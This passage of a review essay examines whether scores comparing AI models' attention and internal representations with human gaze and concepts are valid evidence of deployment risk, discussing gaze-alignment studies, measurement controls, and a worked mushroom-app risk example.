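In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) compared human gaze with the attention of four models that process both images and text. Ten university students looked at 33 pictures of streets, corridors and other everyday places, some of which contained hazards such as traffic or obstacles. Each picture stayed on the screen for ten seconds.

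Wang and Vallejo measured the models' "attention" by asking each model to predict where people would look, not by using its attention weights. Each model returned 20 to 25 points, which the researchers turned into a map. They compared the maps by Pearson correlation, NSS, KL divergence and AUC. AUC measures how reliably a map ranks places where people looked above places where they did not, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

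| Model | Pearson | NSS | AUC | KL (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 2.75 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.51 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| Claude | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

Of the four models, Gemini Pro came first on three scores and last on the fourth, KL divergence. This is probably because KL divergence rises steeply when a model gives almost no weight to a place where people looked, even if the model identifies the places they looked at most. A safety team's choice of score would therefore determine whether it ranked Gemini Pro as the most or least human-like model.

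The results provide little evidence about whether the models notice danger. Wang and Vallejo told the students that they would later pick the pictures they liked most and least, so that they would not search for risks. But they prompted the models to give high weight to hazards, faces, vehicles and text, and to favour the centre slightly. They did not label the hazards or test whether the students or the models noticed them. They also compared the models with chance, which is easy to beat because people tend to look at the middle of a picture. A map marking only the centre would have been a more informative baseline. Without a noise ceiling for these ten viewers, it is hard to judge how good a correlation of 0.57 is.

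### Training models to look where people look

If attention distance matters, reducing it should improve something else. Knights (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* with a vision transformer, an image model from Google. Knights trained only the model's attention layers, using 10,000 pictures paired with maps of where people looked, as approximated by mouse clicks. A control model got the same training, but with each picture paired with a different picture's map.

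The tuned model's attention was closer to people's than the original's or the control's on all five scores. Tuning also changed the model's preference for large objects into a slight preference for small ones, which people share. But the changes were modest. People's attention was more concentrated than the original model's, and tuning closed only about a tenth of that gap.

Making attention more human-like did not change accuracy on ordinary photographs or on two tests of robustness, one using pictures with added noise or fog and the other using objects in unusual positions. Knights did not test safety. The training penalised any change in the model's final summary of the picture, so the stable accuracy is partly by design. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer could improve a model's attention score without changing its performance. When Knights tried a similar procedure on an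 older type of image network, the match with human attention got worse and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a model to control a robot arm, with a penalty for the KL divergence between its attention and predicted human gaze. The model needs no gaze data after training. On a benchmark of ten simulated tasks, such as picking up a bowl next to a plate, it succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the same model without the penalty. More than half of that gain came from one task, on which success rose from 50% to 100%, and the model did worse on two others.

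The controls help explain the gain. When Pani and Yang replaced the gaze maps with uniform ones, success fell to 57.1%, so a penalty on attention doesn't help by itself. Maps from DeepGaze, a program that predicts gaze from single images, gave 86.3%, almost the same as using no gaze maps. The successful maps came from a program that analyses short video clips and was trained on data from people carrying out tasks. This suggests that the robot benefited from information about which objects matter for the task, rather than from imitating human gaze in general. A version trained on maps that marked only the object to be grasped would have tested this directly, but the reported controls do not include one.

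Weighting human gaze too heavily also reduced task success. Averaged over four groups of tasks, success was 82.0% without the penalty and 90.8% with λ = 0.001, but only 41.6% with λ = 10. The study also tested robustness. Under changed lighting, for example, the model trained on gaze succeeded 89.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the model trained without it. The study did not measure whether the robot avoided collisions or injuries, though a robot that picks up the right object more often is probably safer in some settings.

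An earlier experiment, *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025), came closer to measuring a harm. It used gaze recordings from people wearing cameras to train models that describe what the wearer is doing or about to do. Evaluators who did not know which model wrote each description flagged clearly made-up content in 41 of 200 descriptions from the ordinary model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained model. The overlap between the model's attention and human gaze rose from 42% to 68%. In a separate test of accuracy, a version with the same added components but no gaze penalty did not show the improvement, which suggests that the gaze data caused it. The drop in made-up content is encouraging but uncertain, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the two sets of descriptions were independent samples.

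### A detector that needs no human reference

Attention weights can also help to predict errors without any comparison with people. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention is from uniform, meaning an equal share for every token. For T tokens, this is

KL(m‖uniform) = ln T − H(m), where H(m) = −Σ mᵢ ln mᵢ.

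The score is zero when attention is evenly spread and grows as attention becomes more concentrated. For the five-word warning, the score is 0.14 for model P and 0.59 for model Q, so a sink raises it as well.

Van Dijk averaged the score over the tokens of each answer, separately for every head, and trained a simple classifier to predict from these averages whether the answer was correct. The test covered three small open models and four sets of questions. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the classifier ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and about 84% of the time on general trivia. It did so 78% to 80% of the time on questions that require several steps of reasoning, and 77% to 95% of the time on school mathematics, depending on the model. Question or answer length predicted correctness hardly better than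 chance.

Incorrect answers had more moments of extremely concentrated attention than correct ones, mostly on names and other factual words. A rule based on intuition would have missed this, because one might expect a model that lacks the relevant knowledge to spread its attention thinly. The classifier found a usable signal because van Dijk trained it on answers already marked right or wrong. By contrast, none of the gaze studies checked whether a larger distance from people predicts a wrong answer in a particular case.

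The detector relies on a correlation, and van Dijk does not claim that concentrated attention causes errors. No single head was useful on all four sets of questions or in all three models, so monitoring a new model would probably require training a new classifier on its answers.

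## Whether the score measures what it claims to measure

Van Dijk could check the attention detector against a set of right and wrong answers. A distance score cannot be checked this way, because nobody has an independent record of how far a model's concepts are from a person's. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety and intelligence. Since the 1950s, they have worked out what counts as evidence for a score's validity, which is whether it means what its users think it means.

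### Kinds of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked what an investigator can do when no accepted measure of a quality exists. Suppose a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl would look for correlations with other signs of anxiety, such as friends' ratings of a person's tension. They would also check that the score does not correlate with social class or career aims, as it probably would if the test measured ambition.

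They called a postulated quality of this kind a construct. It gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. "Shares human concepts" is also a construct, but its network still has few connections. One might expect, for example, a model with human-like concepts to learn a new human category from few examples or to make the mistakes people make. Without a connection like these, a distance score only describes how two tables of numbers differ.

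Later writers have named many kinds of validity. Five of them matter most for a distance score.

| Kind | What it concerns | A question for a distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the whole construct | Do the test items include the distinctions on which safety depends in this use? |
| Convergent | Whether the score agrees with other measures of the same construct | Do models with a large distance also generalise to new items differently from people? |
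| Discriminant | Whether the score is independent of other constructs | Does the distance mostly reflect a model's size, or its skill at following instructions? |
| Criterion | Whether the score agrees with an accepted standard, now or in the future | Do models with a larger distance cause more harm in use? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score | If a company holds back every model above some distance, which models does it lose, and how do developers respond? |

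Content validity depends on what the score is used for. The 128 objects in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, such as a lion and a banjo, are a reasonable sample of everyday things but a poor sample for a use such as foraging.

Discriminant validity has also been a problem in other AI research. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined attempts to extract a few general capabilities from many test results, using statistical models that psychologists apply to human abilities. The extracted "capabilities" were often little more than a proxy for model size. The distances in Studdiford and colleagues' study depended little on model size, but they may partly have reflected skill at answering questions.

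Criterion validity would settle most arguments, but it is the hardest kind to establish. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out predictive validity, which for AI means whether a score predicts performance in deployment. For the mushroom app, someone would have to compare many apps' distances with the number of poisonings among their users. An early warning is supposed to come before the poisonings, so the evidence would have to come from earlier apps and might not apply to new ones.

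Consequential validity matters because developers will react to any score that decides whether they can release a model. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching that raises a pupil's test score. The test has some validity as a measure of ability if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, but it is a poor measure if only the score does. Similarly, the training in Knights's experiment made an image model's attention more human-like but left its accuracy and robustness unchanged, which counts against reading that attention score as a sign of robustness.

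### One score, several claims

Validity is a property of the inferences people draw from an RSA or CKA score, not of the formula. Cronbach and Meehl said of psychological tests that one validates only "a principle for making inferences". A test may support many inferences, some good and some bad. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise held that validity applies to the meaning of the scores and to the actions people take because of them. Validity also comes in degrees, as Messick (1990) had already stressed in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*.

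Whether the score is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Model T in the earlier example grouped mushrooms by toxicity, and its correlation with ordinary people was −0.66. That is decent evidence that T orders those six pairs differently from those people. It is bad evidence that T lacks the concept "poisonous", which is the one concept T certainly has. It is also misleading as evidence that T would endanger a forager, because grouping mushrooms by toxicity would help a forager avoid the poisonous ones.

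Not all theorists agree that validity belongs to inferences. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) contrasts that view with an instrument-based view, which places validity in the test itself. On one version of the instrument-based view, a test is valid if the quality it targets causes the differences in its scores. The dispute affects practice less than it might seem to, because both sides need evidence about what makes scores differ. For safety work, the inference-based view has the advantage of making people write down what they conclude from a score. Concluding from a distance of 0.4 that a model should not be released needs much more justification than reporting the distance.

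Writing down the inference also helps researchers interpret disappointing results. If a model with a large distance is harmless, there are three possible explanations under Cronbach and Meehl's analysis. The score may not measure conceptual difference, the theory that conceptual difference causes harm may be wrong, or the study may have tested the theory badly. One negative result is not enough to tell which explanation is true.

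### From psychology to AI evaluation

Messick named two general ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, or it can be affected by things unrelated to that construct. A mathematics test with difficult wording has the second fault, because poor readers who know the mathematics lose marks.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary into machine learning. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face. It uses Jacobs and Wallach's list of validities to question both how researchers define a concept and how they measure it. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates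 or statistical tests to compare results. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' version of the framework to studies of whether people could lose control of AI agents. It leaves out criterion validity because the constructs involved have no established gold standard. Distance from human concepts also has no established gold standard. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

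### A test in two parts

Where there is no gold standard, researchers can still change something on purpose and see whether the score reacts as it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turned this idea into a test with two parts and applied it to language models that act as judges of texts. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and should change its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. They define

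S is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct, and R is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters the construct.

The construct in their experiment was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Rewording or reformatting a claim should not change the verdict, but extending it from one river basin to all basins should. Human annotators, rather than a model, decided which edits ought to change the verdict.

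Across seven judges and four subject areas, the judges were very stable (S = 0.945) but missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered (R = 0.319). They would have scored very well in a study that checked only their consistency. Chen and colleagues compare such an instrument to a thermometer stuck at one reading.

They also prove that neither number limits the other, and they warn against combining them. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The two numbers average 0.5 for each judge, even though neither judge's verdict depends on what the text claims.

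Chen and colleagues did not test distance scores, but their idea is easy to apply to such scores. The distance between the mushroom app and its users should hardly change if the developer retrains the same network from a new random start or uses fresh photographs of the same species. It should change clearly if the developer retrains the app to rely on pine needles. Klabunde and colleagues' experiment with a planted giveaway feature in effect tested R. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance passed with an image network and failed with a language network. There is also evidence of a problem with S, as *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) cites a finding by Dujmovic and colleagues that RSA is not robust to perturbations of the input.

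Whether a change to the app should affect the score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Amplifying the app's faint toxicity signal tenfold adds no information, so it should not change a measure of what information the app contains, but it should change a measure of which differences the app represents most strongly. Researchers have to choose which of these they are measuring before they run the test, or they can explain away any result.

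A score with a low S will show gaps that are artefacts. A safety team that trusts it may hold back a good model, or may see so many false alarms that it starts to ignore them. A score with a low R will miss real gaps, which is usually worse for safety because people relax their other checks when the reported gap is small. Researchers have produced both errors on purpose, and their experiments suggest controls that would catch them.

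### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, examined a popular score for how understandable a language model's internals are. The score depends on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Another language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation of the feature, such as "names of fungi". It then gets examples with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those are the words that activate the feature. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the score.

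Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, sampling 100 features from each autoencoder. They then ran it on versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. For one version, they replaced every parameter with random noise of the same mean and spread. For another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

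When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word occurred, the score fell almost to chance, so the procedure does not give everything a high score. A likely explanation for the main result is that a random network still passes on some of the structure of its input. A feature that is active whenever the word "mushroom" appears is easy to describe, and the description is easy to check, whether or not the network has learned anything about mushrooms.

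The trained and random networks received similar scores even though their features differed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few words.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes, as a general rule, running the same analysis on a randomised network as a control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run a great many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and at the usual threshold about one test in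 twenty gives a positive result by chance.

The paper's example is BERT, an older language model, with random weights. In a trial with 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. Effects that are larger than chance but no larger than in a random network are harder to rule out, because they survive the correction. For example, a classifier can often read information from a randomly weighted network's activations, because the input words carry that information and random weights do not destroy it.

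A distance score needs the same baseline. Suppose the mushroom app's similarity to people is 0.30, and the same network with random weights gets 0.28. The 0.30 then reflects very little of what the app has learned, so it gives little reason for comfort or alarm. Other baselines answer narrower questions. Randomising everything except the embeddings shows whether the similarity was already there at the input, and randomising one block of layers shows whether it depends on that block. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar, which seems right, because a score can pass it without measuring the right thing.

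### Scores that survive without a match

Researchers can also scramble the human side of the comparison. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained small language models to match recordings of people's brain activity for 627 sentences. Training raised the CKA between models and brains from 0.10 to 0.34, against a noise ceiling of 0.54. Rahbar then repeated the training with the recordings shuffled, so that each sentence was paired with another sentence's brain activity, and again with pure noise in place of the recordings. The score still reached 0.31, and overall, these targets with no real match to the sentences recovered 83% to 92% of the original score.

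Part of the problem is that even unrelated data can score well above zero on CKA. Rahbar found that shuffled brain data has a CKA of about k/n with the real data, where k is the number of dimensions and n is the number of sentences. With 128 dimensions, that is 0.20 for 627 sentences and would be 0.64 for 200. Unrelated arrangements can differ less when there are many dimensions and few items. Researchers can calculate the k/n baseline before training a model, and a CKA score is hard to interpret without it.

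Another study in the same paper shows how a gap can be an artefact. Rahbar trained a classifier on a multilingual model's activations to detect grammatical errors in one language, then tested it on another, across 17 languages. The more the two languages differed, the worse the classifier transferred, with a correlation of −0.66. For Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages, the classifier did no better than guessing even on the language it was trained on. Leaving these four out halved the share of variance that distance explained. Rahbar does not claim that half the effect is false, because leaving out distant languages would weaken the correlation anyway. The design cannot distinguish a real difference in how the model represents distant languages from a failure of the classifier.

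The same could happen with people. If one country's volunteers give more careless ratings than another's, a model will look further from the careless group, whatever the model's concepts are. To control for this, researchers can check how reliable each group's data are before comparing the groups' distances from the model.

Rahbar's data also show how miscounting independent observations can exaggerate the evidence for an effect. The 17 languages make 272 ordered pairs. In one analysis, treating the pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that a result at least this strong would arise only about six times in 10,000 if there were no real effect. Treating the languages as the units raised the p-value to 0.155, which is negligible evidence of an effect. Treating pairs as independent is also an easy mistake in RSA, where 20 items yield 190 pairs. A proper test therefore shuffles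 the item labels, not the individual pairs.

### Strong signals and faint ones

A network can compute two things equally well but represent one of them far more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to answer two questions about strings of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was the value of a particular digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits added up to an odd number. After training, the network answered both perfectly on strings it had never seen.

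The researchers then looked at the activations just before the output and asked how much of their variation each answer accounted for:

R² = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activations from the answer) / (total variation).

*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation (R²) and the hard one around 5%. The network uses both features in the same way at that point, since it only has to read off two yes-or-no answers. This R² is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' R.

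This happens partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more room in the activations. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other reason is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which leave different patterns in the activations. The researchers also found similar biases in transformers and image networks.

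RSA therefore gave misleading results. Lampinen and colleagues used it to compare the network that computed both features with networks trained on only one of them. The network that computed both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another.

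The mushroom app can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose its activations vary along two independent directions, cap colour with variance a = 10 and toxicity with variance b = 1, and the test set has four mushrooms, one for each combination of pale or dark and edible or poisonous. The CKA between the app and a system that represents only colour is then a/√(a² + b²). The Procrustes similarity, which is the cosine after the best rotation, is √(a/(a + b)). For a system that represents only toxicity, b replaces a in the numerators.

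| App compared with a system that represents | CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| only colour | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| only toxicity | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If the human reference is a group of people who sort mushrooms by colour, this app gets a CKA of 0.995, and an app with no information about poison gets 1.00. Most studies would round away that difference of 0.005, even though only the first app can tell which mushrooms are deadly. If the reference is a toxicologist who thinks only about poison, the first app's CKA is 0.10. It then seems to lack the concept of poison, even though that concept can be read from its activations without error. So the same bias can hide a difference or create a false gap, depending on the reference.

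This also weakens some convergent evidence. Studdiford and colleagues found that CKA, RSA and a Procrustes fit gave closely related results. That agreement is reassuring only if the three measures have different weaknesses, and they all tend to follow the strongest signals.

The best control is to list the distinctions that matter for the intended use and test for each one directly. For the mushroom app, a researcher can check whether a simple classifier can predict toxicity from the app's activations, and whether the app's answers change when only the mushroom's toxicity changes. Measuring the distance between several networks trained on the same task also helps, because it shows how far apart two systems can be while doing the same job.

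Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better formula would be enough. Weighting all directions equally, regardless of variance, would amplify noise, because most directions in their network were irrelevant to its answers. Altering the activations and watching the output gives stronger evidence, but researchers usually alter features they have already found, and they find the strong ones first.

The bias also affects the noise ceiling. If two people both know which mushrooms are poisonous but their brains encode this in incompatible ways, one person's brain activity will not predict the other's, and the ceiling calculation will count their shared knowledge as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without that knowledge.

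### How high a score can go without the information

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score against recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked whether a classifier could read from the artificial data what it could read from the real recordings, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

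For one of the five sets of recordings, CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the artificial data still carried less of this information than the real brain activity. CKA depends mostly on how well the directions with the most variance match, and some of the information lay in other directions. A version of Procrustes distance picked up the weaker directions much earlier. This is consistent with the mushroom example, where it penalised the missing toxicity signal more than CKA did. In one dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

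Cloos and colleagues also looked for the score at which the artificial data carried about as much information as the recordings, but found no consistent threshold. A Procrustes score above 0.5 might count as good for one dataset, while another required more than 0.8. Within a single dataset, the necessary score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 depending on the measure. A rule such as "release only models with a similarity above 0.8" would therefore mean different things for different datasets and measures. Anyone who sets a threshold has to calibrate it for the specific measure and data by finding the score at which the relevant information appears.

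Nobody would deploy optimised noise, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary models. It is more relevant when developers train a model to raise its similarity score, because that is much the same optimisation. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) also cites work on ordinary models in which quite different underlying structures produced similar scores.

### Computing on encrypted data

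At the opposite extreme, a system can work exactly like another but look nothing like it. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while they remain encrypted. In a toy version for addition, you want someone to add 3 and 4 without learning either number, so you add the secret numbers 51 and 28 and hand over 54 and 32. The other person returns 86, and you subtract 79, the sum of your secret numbers, to get 7. Full homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made of additions and multiplications. Every step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to the result of the same step in the original calculation.

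If the mushroom app ran this way, its activations would look like noise and be far from any human reference, even though it would carry out the same steps as the unencrypted app and give the same answers. The gap would come entirely from the format. Comparing the app with baselines that have random weights or shuffled labels would not reveal this, because its activations would look no better than theirs. Finding out what the app was doing would require either observing its behaviour or having the key.

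Homomorphic encryption is a limiting case. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push both brains and trained networks towards simpler formats. Still, it shows that unreadable activations do not prove that a system lacks human concepts.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Researchers often adjust a model's representation before comparing it with people, stretching some directions and shrinking others to fit human answers as well as possible. This is reasonable because a model may have all the right information in slightly the wrong proportions, as the mushroom app does. But the adjustment can also create a resemblance that wasn't there before.

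In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) measured how often the adjustment leads to the wrong conclusion. They fitted each of 20 image models to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. They also made each model's choices as random as people's, whose individual answers match the majority about 68% of the time. Then they used one of the fitted models to generate artificial choices, adjusted all 20 models afresh to predict those choices, and checked whether the model that had generated them predicted them best.

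Avitan and Golan repeated this 600 times for each amount of data, with each model taking a turn as the source. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The success rate rose with more data but levelled off below 80%, even with millions of choices. So in more than one case in five, the model that best predicted the choices had not produced them. The mistakes were systematic, as certain models tended to score highest on data that came from others. They traced these mistakes mainly to how the adjustment changed the arrangement of the pictures.

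The simulation was easier than a real study, where the source is the human mind, because the true source was always among the candidates. In a real study it never is. If a safety team finds that one model predicts people's choices slightly better than another, it cannot conclude that the better predictor has more human-like concepts.

*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) reports a related failure in brain recordings from different people, which researchers often transform to make them comparable. In an artificial test where the true amount of shared structure was known, a very flexible transformation produced an agreement of 0.837, more than the two datasets shared. A much simpler adjustment, subtracting each dataset's own average, could not change the score at all, however well or badly it worked.

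Avitan and Golan's procedure, model recovery, is the control. Before comparing models with people, a researcher can use each candidate model in place of the people and measure how often the method identifies it. If the success rate is low, a less flexible adjustment may raise it, but the models will then predict people's choices less well. Avitan and Golan found that this trade-off was sharp.

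## The argument from a measured gap to a deployment risk

Suppose a distance score passes all of these controls. A safety team that wants to hold back a model because of its score still has to get from the distance to somebody being hurt. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The gap is real and not an artefact of the measurement.
2. It concerns distinctions that matter in the intended use.
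3. The model's behaviour depends causally on the part that differs.
4. Inputs on which the two ways of sorting disagree occur in use.
5. On those inputs, the human way of sorting is the safer one.
6. The resulting errors are harmful, and nobody catches them.

If any premise is false, the gap gives no reason to expect harm in this way, though the model may be dangerous for some other reason. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, given those before it, should be only about 26% confident that all six are true.

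### A real gap that matters for the task

The controls in the previous section catch many artefacts, but a low score can still have several explanations. For example, the mushroom app may score as dissimilar to a toxicologist only because its toxicity signal is faint. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that make judgements about people. If two hidden explanations predict the same observations, collecting more of those observations cannot distinguish them. Testing the app's activations directly for a toxicity signal would therefore help the safety team, but collecting more similarity scores would not.

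A real gap may still be irrelevant to the intended use. This objection defeats any argument that rests only on a general score over everyday objects. The best reply is to give more weight in the comparison to the differences that matter for the task.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to do this in *Concept frustration*. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other, but a traveller who goes below the surface can get closer to both at once. Because the traveller lacks the concept of depth, the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

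Parisini and colleagues call this frustration. A feature j that a model has learned frustrates two human concepts, 1 and 2, if

sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ⱼ × S₂ⱼ),

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the two concepts, and S₁ⱼ and S₂ⱼ are their similarities to the feature. In the example, both distances shrink as depth increases, so both S values are negative and their product is positive. But Z₁₂ is negative, because one distance usually grows as the other shrinks.

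The researchers simulated a round world and a flat one 50 times each. In the flat world, depth has no effect on the two distances. They trained models to judge from a signal whether a treasure lay within a fixed distance, then computed a frustration score in two ways. When they weighted each direction in the activations by how much the model's answer depended on it, the score was higher in the round world (p = 0.005). Without the weighting, the score did not clearly separate the two worlds (p = 0.12). The unweighted score may have reflected the same effect more weakly, so the two p-values don't show how much better the weighted one is. Still, the result suggests that a measure built around a task can reveal a conflict between human concepts and a model's features that a task-blind distance would miss.

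### A difference that reaches the user

A model can also contain a difference that it never uses. The app might represent the background of every photograph but ignore it when deciding what is edible. Researchers can test for this by altering the part that differs and seeing whether the answer changes. Even a difference that has no effect today can influence what the model learns from later training. The next section covers the evidence on how often different representations lead to different behaviour.

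A measured gap may not matter if users never send the app a photograph on which the two ways of sorting disagree. Researchers choose test items to reveal differences, while most foragers might photograph the same ten common species. But a developer's own test data are a poor guide to what users will send. Mukundan and colleagues point out that randomly dividing one dataset into training and test examples can put the same misleading cue in both, such as dead leaves around every destroying angel.

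Safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, seldom cover a shift between the training data and the data in use. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and placed only five in the category for problems like this one, which researchers have documented well but safety testers tend to ignore.

The risk in deployment depends on how often the disputed inputs occur. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the share of real queries of the relevant kind. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in real conversations. The estimated failure rate in use was therefore about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000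 for hate, a proportionally larger difference than on the benchmark.

### Whose sorting is safer, and who notices an error

The premise that people sort more safely is often the weakest in the argument. Model L groups mushrooms by looks, as ordinary people do, which is how people come to eat poisonous ones such as the destroying angel. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system doing what its makers intend, because what they intend can cause harm. An app that matches a forager's concepts perfectly may meet all the forager's expectations and still lead them to eat a deadly mushroom.

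The premise is more plausible when the harm depends on how people understand things. Whether a remark humiliates someone or a disclosure betrays a confidence depends a great deal on people's concepts, whereas a mushroom's toxicity does not. A chatbot that classifies remarks differently from the people who receive them will probably make hurtful mistakes, and no independent test, like a toxicology test for mushrooms, could show that the chatbot was right. Even then, the relevant people are those the remark affects, and they may disagree with the average rater.

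Finally, an expert can be relied on to catch the errors only if the expert knows where to look. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) takes up a comparison by Darling (2021) between robots and animals. People have long lived with animals that make their own decisions and sometimes cause unexpected harm. They limit the harm by learning what an animal can and cannot do, then adapting their own behaviour and surroundings. A farmer can fence in a bull without sharing its concepts. So a large gap can be tolerable if people can predict what the system will do. The comparison is less reassuring for AI in one respect, because developers replace their models far faster than animals evolve, and experience with one version may not apply to the next.

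### A risk calculation for three apps

The mushroom example shows how the last few premises combine. Call a photograph disputed if two ways of sorting would give different answers for it. For models L and T, these are the look-alikes, on which sorting by looks and sorting by toxicity conflict. For model S, they are photographs whose background suggests one answer while the mushroom itself suggests another. If foragers send N photographs, then

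uncaught errors = N × (share disputed) × (error rate on those) × (share of errors not caught).

The table uses invented figures for 100,000 photographs, along with the representational distances from the earlier example.

| Model | Distance from people (1 − ρ) | Disputed | Error rate | Not caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (toxicity) | 1.66 | 2% | 1% | 20% | 4 |
| L (looks) | 0.06 | 2% | 30% | 20% | 120 |
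| S | 1.83 | 10% | 30% | 20% | 600 |

Ranking the models by their distance from people gives a different order from ranking them by risk. S is the furthest from people and the most dangerous, but T is almost as far away and is the safest by some margin. A team that released only the model closest to people would choose L and let through 30 times as many errors as it would with T.

L's errors also occur on photographs where L and an ordinary forager agree, so no measure of their disagreement could find them. A forager who sees the same resemblance as L has little reason to doubt its answer, so assuming that foragers catch 80% of every model's errors favors L. If foragers caught only 40% of L's errors, the total would rise from 120 to 360.

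The calculation leaves out errors on undisputed photographs and the severity of each error. If T were wrong about just 0.1% of the other 98,000 photographs, and foragers again missed a fifth of those errors, that would add about 20 missed errors, five times as many as the table gives for T. Severity matters because calling a destroying angel edible may kill someone, while calling a chanterelle poisonous only means that somebody misses a meal.

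Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation for American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the researchers' standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. These figures rest on rough estimates of use and do not measure actual harm, but they show how two models with the same failure rate can carry very different risks.

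### Three routes to harm

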